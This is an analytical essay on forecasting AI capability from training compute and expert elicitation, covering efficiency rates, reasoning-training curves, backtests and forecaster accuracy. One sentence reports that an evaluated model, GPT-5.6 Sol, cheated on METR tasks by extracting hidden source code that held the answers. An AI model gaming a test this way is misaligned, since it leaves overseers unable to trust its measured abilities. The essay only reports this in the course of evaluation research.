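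The base year also affects the rate. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of increasingly large models that all use mixture-of-experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each word and roughly doubles efficiency. The models' efficiency advantage over an LSTM of the same compute grows by about 63% a year, because the transformer's advantage grows with scale, while their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two. A rate measured from a 2012 baseline can thus include gains that developers get just by using more compute. The slope of a 2026 curve already contains such gains, so adding them again through g would count them twice.

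Scale dependence matters most if compute stops growing. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula in which capability is min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms help only while A is smaller than T, so if T stays fixed, capability can never exceed T^2. They also give a reason to doubt such a ceiling. Developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they were planning large runs, and if compute were scarce they would look for methods that suit small ones.

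### Deciding when two models perform equally well

Every estimate of efficiency compares the compute behind two models that perform equally well, so it depends on how equal performance is defined. Loss doesn't measure the effect of later training, and a single benchmark can't compare a very weak model with a very strong one. For their pilot survey of experts and superforecasters about a threefold acceleration in AI progress, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute defined the effective compute gained between an earlier and a later model as the factor by which the earlier model's team would have had to increase its compute to match the later model. The team would use the algorithms of its own time and have about three months to adapt them to the larger scale. A hypothetical panel of experts would judge whether the models match by comparing their economic value, using benchmarks and other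 investigations.

The participants then estimated the chance that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median expert said 20% and the median superforecaster 8%. Both groups thought growth in physical compute was unlikely to speed up much, and the pace of improvements made after initial training was the most likely to. When told to assume that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the groups nearly agreed, at 20.5% and 18%. Assuming high scores on day-long research tasks hardly changed their answers, because many participants already expected such scores.

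These numbers come from a small pilot, and METR calls them only suggestive. Participants' answers to several questions differed by orders of magnitude, and some participants seem to have understood the definitions differently.

A forecaster who used the imagined panel's verdicts to test a capability curve could be reasoning in a circle. To judge how much compute the earlier team would have needed, the panel has to know what the old methods would achieve at scales where nobody used them. An elicited capability curve estimates this, so the panel would need the curve, or something like it, to measure effective compute.

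Suppose a model trained with 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2028 solves 65% of the tasks. The forecaster finds 65% on the 2026 curve, reads off 10^27.56 FLOP, and concludes that algorithms have become 36 times as efficient. If he then plots the model at that corrected compute, it lies on the curve. If the model had solved 30%, he would have concluded that algorithms were 1.7 times as efficient, and the model would still lie on the curve. No result could count against the curve, because he counts every error in it as algorithmic progress. To test the curve, he needs an efficiency estimate from another source, such as different benchmarks or an experiment that trains old and new methods at the same scale.

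### Asking experts about better algorithms

A forecaster could ask experts what models would achieve at each level of effective compute, a quantity that Davidson's model and *GATE* already use. But to an expert, "10^28 FLOP of effective compute, with 2026 as the base" means the same as "10^28 FLOP with 2026 methods", the condition already used in the running example. The effective-compute wording is less familiar, and the forecaster still needs a rate to turn the answers into dates.

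The forecaster could instead elicit the efficiency rate as a separate input, like the one in Cotra's model, and replace it when better estimates appear without asking anyone to redraw the curve. The question has to name the performance measure and the level, for example: "How many times less training compute will the best developer need at the end of 2028 than at the end of 2026 to solve 50% of these tasks?" Asking the same question about 90% of the tasks would test for a tilt. An expert who expects equal gains at every scale would give the same factor both times, say 9. One who expects the growing gain in the table would answer about 9 for 50% of the tasks and about 27 for 90%.

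If this rate and the curve's slope are based on the same history, the simulation should not draw them independently. With a slope of 1.10, a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency raises the logit by 0.86 a year at fixed compute. With a slope of 0.55, the same improvement would require a 36-fold yearly gain. Lower slopes therefore imply higher rates, and independent draws would produce combinations that contradict the historical data. For the same reason, Ho and colleagues are much less uncertain about progress at fixed compute, which they put at 0.1 to 0.5 units of capability a year, than about the reduction in compute, which they put at 1 to 50 times.

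The most thorough option is a grid in which experts estimate the share of tasks solved at several levels of compute with methods from each of several years. The forecaster can then see how the curve shifts and tilts without assuming that compute and algorithms are interchangeable. But five levels of compute and three years require 15 estimates, or 45 if each answer has a low, middle and high value. Experts also have to imagine methods that nobody has invented, which the original question was designed to avoid. Their answers for 2030 might reflect general optimism about AI more than any view about algorithms.

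The forecaster may need only a small part of the grid. He could keep the five questions about 2026 methods and add two about end-of-2028 methods, at 10^25 and 10^28 FLOP. Answers of 24% and 90% would imply a ninefold gain with no tilt, while 19% and 94% would imply a slope of 1.4. He could check the answer at 10^25 first, since training a model of that size at the end of 2028 would cost a small fraction as much as the largest run.

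## When new training and inference methods change the shape of the curve

A multiplier can represent better algorithms only if the curve keeps its shape. Suppose models trained with an old method level off at 65% of the tasks, however much compute they get, and a new method raises this to 90%. No amount of effective compute on the old curve corresponds to 90%, so the multiplier can't be calculated. A multiplier also fails if capability starts to depend on something that the horizontal axis leaves out. Since developers began training language models to reason in 2024, the models have changed in ways like these.

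### Reasoning training and inference compute

Reinforcement learning for reasoning starts with a model pre-trained to predict text. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions, and writes out its working. Training makes the kinds of working that led to correct answers more likely. The resulting model can often solve harder problems by working for longer, so its score depends on inference compute as well as training compute.

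One trained model therefore has a range of capabilities. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained an open model with 14 billion parameters on mathematics problems and tested it on a reasoning task called BoxNet. The model solved 9.9% of the problems in one attempt, and 51.0% at least once in 1,024 attempts. The higher figure matters only to someone who can recognise a correct answer among many wrong ones. The software around a model can also change its score without changing its training compute. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a set of interactive puzzles with the testers' standard software and 99.9% with a proprietary layer.

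The proposed question for the running example allows one attempt per task and limits the cost of computation to a skilled person's pay. These limits make the experts' answers comparable, but the answers don't show what a larger budget would add. Some users already have very large budgets. The median OpenAI researcher used about $2,400 worth of AI agents' work a day in October 2026, up from $1,500 in September, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

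Reasoning training can raise a model's score for one attempt while lowering its score for 1,024 attempts. Cheng and colleagues found that this was the most common pattern, especially in mathematics, although on BoxNet both scores rose, from 3.8% for one attempt and 34.0% for 1,024. In such cases, the new method is equivalent to extra training compute when measured on single attempts but worse than no extra training when measured on 1,024, so no single compute multiplier could describe it.

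### Why GPT-5 needed less training compute than GPT-4.5

Earlier GPT models were each about 100 times larger than the last. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to continue that trend. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including coding and search.

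Before reasoning methods, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for later training. Epoch estimates that reasoning methods made tripling later-training compute at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. Tripling later-training compute adds only 2% to the total, whereas tripling pre-training compute almost triples it. The curve of capability against total training compute therefore rises almost vertically until later training takes up a large share of the total.

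That couldn't last long. Epoch cites an estimate that developers could scale up post-training compute tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pre-training compute, it would match pre-training in eight months, and tripling post-training again would then be about as expensive as tripling pre-training. Epoch therefore expected total training compute to start growing again, with GPT-6 probably needing more than GPT-4.5.

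Epoch also estimates that reasoning methods let a developer match an earlier model's performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. The estimate uses limited data, and the saving depends on the benchmark. If forecasters treat the saving as an ordinary efficiency multiplier, a tenfold correction might place GPT-5 correctly on the curve for one set of tasks but badly on the curve for another.

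OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch thinks the necessary experiments and training data would have taken too long while competitors were ahead in coding. Such choices are a problem for dated forecasts, which usually project the compute of the largest training run and assume that it produces the best model. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute. The largest runs grew about fivefold a year, which would compound to a factor of 56 over the same period.

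A curve fitted to an old method may still be accurate for that method after developers adopt a new one. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow estimated how benchmark scores rise with pre-training compute, using eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months of each other. GPT-4.5 scored on or above the extrapolated trend. An expert could therefore have predicted GPT-4.5's scores accurately and still misjudged the best model of 2025, because OpenAI had moved to another method.

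### What sets the ceiling

Reinforcement learning has its own capability curve. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) measuring it. For a fixed pre-trained model, they describe the share of problems solved by

R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

where C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning and R0 is the share solved at the start. A is the ceiling, the share that the model would approach with unlimited reinforcement learning. Cmid is the midpoint, the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets the steepness. This is a logistic curve in log compute that runs from R0 to A.

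In their standard run, B is 1.92, which gives a slope of 4.4 per order of magnitude on the logit scale used for the running example, compared with the expert's 1.10. The model has made about 1% of its gain at a tenth of the midpoint compute and 99% at ten times the midpoint. For a fixed base model and recipe, nearly all the benefit of reinforcement learning therefore comes over a range of two orders of magnitude of compute.

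| Run | Midpoint (GPU-hours) | Steepness B | Ceiling A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 8 billion parameters | 2,542 | 1.92 | 61.0% |
| Longer answers, up to 32,000 tokens | 11,272 | 1.89 | 64.5% |
| Larger batches, 2,048 instead of 768 | 10,909 | 1.70 | 64.5% |
| Larger base model | 4,242 | 1.65 | 71.0% |

Repeated runs suggest a margin of error of about two percentage points in the estimated ceiling. Longer answers and larger batches raise the ceiling but slow the model's progress towards it. After 4,000 GPU-hours, the standard run has made 70% of its eventual gain and the run with longer answers only 12%. Someone comparing the two runs at that point would probably pick the recipe with the lower ceiling.

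Seemingly minor technical choices also moved the ceiling. More precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised it from 52% to 61%, and a different loss function (the formula that turns rewards into changes to the model) raised it substantially. Other choices, such as how to average the loss or rescale the rewards, mostly affected how quickly the model approached the ceiling. The paper is inconsistent about the scheme for generating answers while the model is still being updated. The abstract lists it among the choices that mainly affect efficiency, but an appendix says it also moves the ceiling.

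When Khatri and colleagues removed improvements one at a time from their finished recipe, the ceiling hardly changed. More precise arithmetic, for example, made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once the other improvements were in place. The effect of a single improvement therefore depends on the rest of the recipe, and a ceiling measured under one recipe may not apply to the next.

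Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run and used it to predict results up to 100,000. It predicted the later results well, and its estimated ceiling of 64.5% was close to where the model levelled off. A power law fitted to the same data gave a ceiling of 100%. However, the test problems came from the same mathematics collection as the training problems.

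To test the curve on other subjects, Cheng and colleagues fitted both this S-curve and a straight line in log compute to two training runs, then extended each run to nearly twice the compute. The two formulas were almost indistinguishable within the fitted range. Beyond it, a model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while one trained on mathematics and code levelled off, as the S-curve predicted. Predictions were reliable for mathematics but less so for coding and planning. Even this test covered only about a doubling of compute, or 0.3 orders of magnitude, whereas the running example spans four.

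Pre-training also affects the curve for reinforcement learning. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models on human chess games, then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. They tested 36 combinations of pre-training and reinforcement learning. Models with a lower pre-training loss scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and models pre-trained on more games improved faster. A language model trained on mathematics showed a similar pattern.

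Two models with the same total training compute can differ in capability because their developers divided it differently between reinforcement learning and other training. For the smallest chess model in the comparison, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew. An expert who estimates what the best model could do with 10^28 FLOP has to guess the best division at a scale where nobody has tested one.

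### Separate curves for base models and reasoning

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, by Haosen Ge and two colleagues, applies a similar idea to METR's time horizons, with release date instead of compute on the horizontal axis. It describes the horizon as

horizon = γ1 × base × (1 + γ2 × reasoning)

where "base" and "reasoning" are each S-curves over time, and the reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning training. Because the two multiply, a new S-curve can keep overall growth looking roughly exponential while the older one flattens. Growth then stops after the last S-curve levels off, unless another breakthrough adds a new one.

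The fit puts the inflection point, where growth starts to slow, at November 2024 for base models and June 2026 for reasoning. A simpler fit with one S-curve for everything puts it at June 2025. The claim that progress had already passed its inflection point when the paper came out in February 2026 is based on this simpler fit.

Ge and his colleagues caution that their closer fit uses more parameters, meaning adjustable numbers in the fitted curves, not the size of the AI models. METR's exponential has two parameters and the two-part trend has six, for only 15 AI models. At most eight of the 15 came out after reasoning training began, so the reasoning curve is fitted to very few points. The single S-curve, with three parameters, has by far the smallest squared error, but it is also the only one of these curves that they fitted by minimising that error.

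Later measurements count against the single S-curve. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so this one implied that horizons would never exceed twice their June 2025 value. Horizons would pass that limit in January 2026 if they kept doubling every seven months, or in October 2025 if they doubled every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that need judgement. AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful.

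Developers' own data also show no slowdown. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes METR's review of Anthropic's internal data, which found that scores on a benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and none of it to faster growth in compute, but Anthropic removed most of the supporting evidence from the published report. On OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, progress since August 2025 has averaged 16.4 points a year, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 since late 2024.

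These results mostly concern tasks that a program can mark, and even those can mislead. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated cheating, such as extracting hidden source code that contained the answer. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that progress on real work is much slower. In OpenAI's own research, the length of task that its agents complete 80% of the time grew far less between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predict.

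The agents still improved, though more slowly than METR's trend. They completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, although OpenAI warns that staff may have changed which tasks they assign. The evidence is fairly strong that performance on tasks with checkable answers had not plateaued by autumn 2026. The record is too short to tell whether the same is true of less structured work.

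The two-part curve is harder to reject. It gives nearly the same forecasts as METR's exponential until July 2026, so only data from the last few months can distinguish them. It also allows growth to resume after a breakthrough, and someone could count AI's help with AI research as a breakthrough. To make the claim testable, Ge and his colleagues would have to define "breakthrough" in advance.

### How a panel could represent a new method

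A forecaster could elicit separate curves for different methods. The expert in the running example could also estimate the share of tasks that models without reasoning training would solve at each of the five compute levels. This adds five answers, or 15 if she gives low, middle and high estimates. If the gap between her two curves shrinks at high compute, she expects reasoning training to help less at that scale. The forecaster also has to ask which method developers will use at each scale, since GPT-4.5's curve was little help in predicting GPT-5. Experts can only draw a separate curve for a method they already know.

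Another option is to add inference compute as a second axis. Asking about three inference budgets at each of five training levels requires 15 answers, ten more than before. The forecaster could instead add only two questions, on performance at 10^25 and 10^27 training FLOP with 100 times the normal inference budget per task. With the normal budget, the expert's answers at those levels are 10% and 50%, and the fitted curve passes through both. If she says 18% and 67% for the larger budget, it doubles the odds of solving a task at both levels. On the fitted curve, that has the same effect as about 4.3 times as much training compute, so a multiplier on training compute is enough to represent the larger budget. If she says 18% and 80%, the odds double at 10^25 but quadruple at 10^27, and the curve needs a different slope for each budget. To put dates on the forecast, the forecaster would then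 also have to project what users will spend on inference.

The panel could also give a probability that a new method arrives. The question needs a checkable definition of a new method, such as one that matches the best earlier model with a tenth of the pre-training compute. At a minimum, each expert gives the chance that such a method exists by the end of 2028 and the share of tasks a 10^28 FLOP model would then solve.

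Suppose the expert gives a 30% chance that a new method arrives and expects a score of 95% if it does. Without the method, and ignoring gradual improvements, the fitted curve gives 75%. The weighted average is 81%, a score she doesn't expect in either case, so the forecaster should report the two outcomes separately. He also has to avoid counting the same progress twice, because a yearly efficiency rate that includes the arrival of reasoning training already contains one such jump.

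The expert has little history on which to base the 30%. The data that Ge and his colleagues used cover just under seven years and contain one new method on the scale of reasoning training. If such methods arrived at random at a constant rate, that would suggest a 26% chance of another within two years, but the 95% confidence interval for the rate puts that chance anywhere from under 1% to about 80%. Ge and his colleagues leave the question to people who know the field.

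None of these designs can establish the ceiling of a method that nobody has tried. Khatri and colleagues had a working method and needed thousands of GPU-hours of results before they could estimate its ceiling. Most of the runs by Shen and colleagues were too short to show a ceiling. An expert who says that models trained with an unknown method would solve 95% of the tasks has no such results on which to base that estimate.

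## Checking the curve and the experts against real models

A capability curve drawn from expert judgements can be wrong because capability may not follow any smooth curve as training compute grows, or because the experts may put the curve in the wrong place. Researchers have tested these possibilities separately. Some fit curves to the scores of older models and check them against the scores of newer ones, while others collect people's forecasts and later compare them with the results.

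### Backtests on 38 models

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, by Govind Pimpale and three colleagues, backtests its forecasting methods, using only earlier data to predict results that are already known. The team sorted 38 language models with scores on six benchmarks into four groups by release date. They fitted each method to the first group to predict the second, then to the first two to predict the third, and then to the first three to predict the fourth.

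They compared six methods, each starting from either training compute or release date. Two predict the benchmark score directly with an S-curve. The other four first predict a measure of general ability and then convert it into a score. That measure is either the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two models' answers, or the first principal component, a weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures most of the differences between models. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error in percentage points for the best models of their time or compute level.

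| Method | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

For the best models of their time, release date gave the most accurate forecasts, probably because it reflects better methods as well as growing compute. When the team fitted and tested simple S-curves on all the models, compute did better, with an error of 10.2 points compared with 14.6 for release date. Unlike release date, compute distinguishes between small and large models released in the same month. A compute curve therefore seems better suited to estimating what a model of a given size can do than to predicting next year's best score. But the evidence is thin because few models were the best of their time and some test periods lasted only two months.

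Pimpale's team also made real forecasts for January 2026. They used release date and Elo rating because developers no longer publish training compute for most leading models. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems from the code-sharing site GitHub, they forecast 54% for models with simple supporting software and 87% for the best systems. According to Epoch AI, the best result at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, so the 87% forecast was about six points too high. Testing the 54% forecast would require running newer models with the same simple software.

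Flaws in the benchmark make the six-point miss hard to interpret. Epoch AI cites analyses that estimate 5–10% of the problems contain errors. If correct solutions fail the tests on those problems, a model that scores 80.9% has solved 85–90% of the others, which is about what the team forecast. If the error rate were 15%, no model could reach 87% by solving problems correctly. The team had assumed a ceiling of 100%.

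Epoch doubts that flawed problems held scores down to 80%, because 87% of the problems have been solved by at least one of the models it has run. But the problems come from public code, and a model might pass a faulty test by reproducing a fix it saw in training. Nobody can tell from the total score how far exposure in training offsets the points lost to faulty tests.

On two other benchmarks, the forecasts were too low. The team expected the best systems to score 66% on Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles, but they scored 82%. On RE-Bench, where 1 is the score of human experts, the team forecast 0.73 and the best result was 1.13. That forecast assumed little effort to get the best performance from the models, and the result covers only five of the seven tasks. The team had expected models to reach 1 in about December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. They had warned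 that their method might be too conservative because it ignored reasoning models.

### Where compute curves stayed put and where they moved

Zhang and colleagues tested whether curves based only on compute stay valid as methods improve. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-shaped boundary that 98% of models with a given amount of pre-training compute should not exceed. They divided open-weight models into four periods, the last ending in March 2025, and tested each period's boundary on the next period's models. On four benchmarks (BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR), the share of newer models at or below the boundary was within two percentage points of 98%.

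The boundary moved most on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, and to a lesser extent on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions exactly. Post-training also raises scores most on these two benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, which tests mostly knowledge, pre-trained models are already close to the boundary.

The stable results are weaker evidence than they seem, because even a boundary set much too high, with every model at or below it, would miss the 98% target by only two points. On a second measure, which also penalises boundaries for being too high, the compute curve did only about a fifth better on newer models than a single fixed score at every level of compute.

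Most of the periods were also only three months long. If efficiency tripled every year, three months of progress would raise a score of 50% in the running example to only 53%. Many of the newer models were new versions of old ones. Llama 3 8B alone was the starting point for more than 100 models in each period, and their pre-training had not changed. The tests stayed within the range of compute that both periods covered, so they did not check whether the curve could be extended beyond it.

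A longer test by Zhang and colleagues is more persuasive. They evaluated another 2,400 open-weight models from April 2024 to March 2026, including new families such as Qwen3 and Gemma 3. The old boundaries mostly stayed above the best new scores. The main exceptions were on MATH Level 5, where the gains came mostly from models with a lot of compute. In the running example, a year of threefold progress would raise 50% to 63%, which should be noticeable. However, the team chose most of these models by their popularity on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, so the scores may be lower than the best developers could achieve with each amount of compute.

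In some of the data, compute predicted benchmark scores poorly. Among leading models, scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose with compute, but scores on MATH Level 5 and a mock mathematics competition did not. On an older leaderboard, extra compute eventually brought little or no gain on any benchmark except MMLU. The researchers suspect that the other benchmarks were too old or that their questions had leaked into training data.

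These results suggest that how quickly better algorithms make a compute curve obsolete depends on the task. On the four stable benchmarks, a boundary fitted by early 2025 still worked as an upper limit for the following year's open-weight models, but for hard mathematics, boundaries went out of date within months. A forecaster who applied one efficiency rate to both kinds of task would probably correct too much on the stable benchmarks and too little on hard mathematics. Before choosing a rate for the running example, he should check whether its tasks depend more on knowledge or on long reasoning.

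### Task length within model families

Whitfill and colleagues held methods nearly constant by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. They estimated each model's time horizon, mostly from benchmark scores, and plotted it against training compute on logarithmic scales. Straight lines with a common slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups of results, over about four orders of magnitude of compute. Correcting for models whose developers had not balanced size and training data efficiently raised this to 95%.

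At the estimated slope, a model with ten times the compute can handle tasks about 2.8 times as long. The earlier comparison of models from different years gave a factor of about five, but that included the effect of better methods. The two families' similar slopes suggest that their different methods shifted the curve sideways without changing its slope much, which is the assumption behind effective compute.

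Two families are too few to establish this in general, and the study fit the line to all 30 data points, so it did not test it on later models. From the slope, Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms became about 3.5 times as efficient each year, with a 95% interval from 2 to 37. So a line can fit well even when its sideways shift is very uncertain.

Time horizons also levelled off somewhat for the largest models. A curve that allows for this fits slightly better than a straight line and changes the forecast considerably. The team modelled what would happen if OpenAI's compute grew more slowly from about 2028, as the company's own projections imply. This slowdown would delay AI reaching a one-week time horizon by two years under the straight line and by seven years under the flattening curve.

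### How well people have forecast AI progress

The AI Digest ran a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress to the end of 2025. Epoch AI published the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The respondents were an unusual group. They came mainly through the AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Almost three-quarters reported professional or academic experience in AI, though most of these had five years or less.

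The table compares their median forecasts with the results and, where available, with the forecasts Pimpale's team made for the best systems. For RE-Bench, it uses the team's forecast that assumed little effort to get the best out of the models.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey began | Median forecast | Pimpale's team | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 87% | 80.9% |
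| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 0.73 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | – | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | – | 40.7% |

The respondents' forecasts were close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, somewhat off on SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld, and 20 points too low on Cybench. On the two benchmarks where the comparison is fair, their forecasts were similar to the fitted curve's and wrong in the same direction.

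Some of the error on Cybench arose because several respondents expected AI developers to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking benchmark, since these would attract scrutiny. Others said the tasks were hard but did not extrapolate from past scores. Asking what a model could score if someone tested it, as the running example does, would remove the first problem.

The final median doesn't show how much the FrontierMath forecasts changed during the survey. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best reported score rose from 2% to 24%. The median forecast made before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median forecast made afterwards was about 10% above it. A panel's answers about compute could shift just as much if an impressive model came out between two rounds.

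Some respondents also gave 80% intervals. Between 70% and 87% of these contained the result, depending on the benchmark, and the average was 81%, so the group was neither clearly overconfident nor underconfident. But everyone forecast the same five results, and a different score on one or two benchmarks could have changed the average a lot. Respondents did worse on questions that weren't about benchmarks. Only 58% of their intervals for AI companies' revenue contained the true figure, which was almost twice the median forecast.

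Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted benchmark results one year ahead about as accurately as those who expected it later. Their accuracy is therefore little help in deciding which group to believe about the more distant future, or about models trained with 10^29 FLOP.

The Forecasting Research Institute found larger errors in its expert panel's forecasts. The panel's median forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of hard programming problems, were 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed in late 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, about five years ahead of the forecast. The Institute also cites an earlier study in which experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

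The 33% score is good evidence that the panel was too pessimistic, but not that a model would score 33% on a typical new set of problems. A reader commented that the set contained only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best models before it had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more of 15 problems about 5% of the time, and the best of several such models would do so more often. The benchmark's problems also change over time, so later models could score lower on a harder set, although the Institute says the question will resolve to at least 33%.

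Expertise may not be the main problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared forecasts from its 2022 tournament on 38 questions that had been resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, although the tournament also covered subjects other than AI.

None of these exercises included questions about compute, so they don't show how well experts judge what a model could do with a given amount of compute and given methods. An elicited capability curve depends only on that judgement, and nobody has measured its accuracy.

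### Experts and models on the cost of energy

Energy research offers a closer comparison between elicitation and fitted curves. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared forecasts of the cost of six energy technologies with actual costs in 2019. Some forecasts came from expert elicitations, and the others came from statistical models fitted to the data available in various past years.

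One type of model used Wright's law, under which the cost of a technology falls by a fixed proportion each time cumulative production doubles. It resembles a capability-versus-compute curve because the forecaster needs a separate projection, of production in one case and compute in the other, to get a date. The other type used a version of Moore's law, in which cost falls at a steady rate over time. It resembles a trend in benchmark scores by release date.

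The models' ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. CMCC's press release on the study, *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, reports that the models' median forecasts were also closer for five of the six technologies. But both experts and models underestimated progress, with median forecasts above the actual cost for five technologies. The researchers think that new policies and markets had changed the whole energy sector in ways that past data didn't reflect and most experts hadn't anticipated.

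Narrow ranges like these experts' are common in technology forecasting. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) reports that reviews of past forecasts often find experts seriously overconfident about the cost and performance of technologies. This is a reason to widen experts' ranges when fitting a compute curve, unless the panel has shown good calibration on similar questions.

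Meng and colleagues warn against concluding that models always forecast better than experts. They compared forecasts for six technologies over at most ten years, and the technologies' costs were correlated, so the comparison amounts to fewer than six independent tests. The models also had past costs to work from. At 10^25 FLOP, a forecaster has measured scores and should probably trust a curve fitted to them over the experts. There are no scores at 10^29 FLOP, so the forecaster has to extrapolate that curve or ask experts, who may be doing the same extrapolation informally.

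Forecasters could also ask experts about something easier to judge. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* had experts rate how complex a technology's parts were and how much they needed customising, then used the history of similar technologies to convert the ratings into rates of cost reduction. In tests on wind power and two kinds of solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with 83–100% of the actual costs. Nobody seems to have tried this for compute, but an AI forecaster could ask experts how many steps each task takes and how easily a model could check its own work, then use measured curves from benchmarks with similar tasks.

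### How to score an elicited curve

To score an expert's answers, the forecaster has to run new models on the fixed set of tasks under the conditions in the question. He also needs each model's training compute and an independent estimate of how much more efficient its methods are than those of 2026. He then compares each model's result with the answers he recorded before that model came out.

A good scoring rule rewards accuracy and penalises ranges that are too narrow or too wide. The pinball loss, which Zhang and colleagues use in a smoothed form to fit their boundaries, does this. Suppose an expert believes there is a probability τ that the true share is below q, and the result is y. The loss is

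τ(y − q) if y is at least q

(1 − τ)(q − y) if y is below q

Each expert's low, middle and high estimates correspond to τ = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Suppose a model trained with 10^27 FLOP and end-2026 methods solves 62% of the tasks. The table gives the losses, in percentage points, for three experts who all gave 50% as their middle estimate.

| Low, middle and high estimates | Loss for low | Loss for middle | Loss for high | Total |
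|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35%, 50%, 65% | 2.7 | 6.0 | 0.3 | 9.0 |
| 45%, 50%, 55% | 1.7 | 6.0 | 6.3 | 14.0 |
| 5%, 50%, 95% | 5.7 | 6.0 | 3.3 | 15.0 |

The first expert did best. The second was too confident, and the third gave a range too wide to be much use. One result isn't enough to tell who is best calibrated, so the forecaster should average the losses over several models.

The experts' estimates are for the best model that any developer could train, so they are harder to score. If a model trained with 10^26 FLOP and end-2026 methods solves 35% of the tasks, the expert's answer of 25% was too low. If it solves 15%, the expert may still be right, because another developer might have done better. Zhang and colleagues deal with this by estimating a high percentile across thousands of models, but only a handful of models exist at the largest scales.

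The slope of the curve is easier to test than its position. Suppose a developer trains two models in 2028 with the same methods, one with 10^25 FLOP and one with 10^26. If better methods help equally at both scales, the efficiency rate cancels out and the logits of the two scores should still differ by 1.10. Scores of 24% and 49% would match the curve's slope, even though both are well above the expert's original answers. Scores of 24% and 36% would imply about half that slope. Whitfill and colleagues made the same kind of comparison within model families.

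The forecaster should also score two alternatives that need no experts: a compute curve fitted to existing models' scores and a simple trend by release date. If the elicited curve doesn't beat them, the panel hasn't improved the forecast. Based on the backtest by Pimpale's team, the release-date trend may be harder to beat.

### When developers do not publish training compute

Most of this scoring depends on knowing how much compute went into each model. For the leading closed models, outsiders usually have to estimate it. A common approximation for pre-training is

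C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Developers of leading models often keep both numbers private. If each estimate could be wrong by a factor of three, the estimate of compute could be wrong by a factor of nine. The formula also leaves out later training, which can be substantial for reasoning models.

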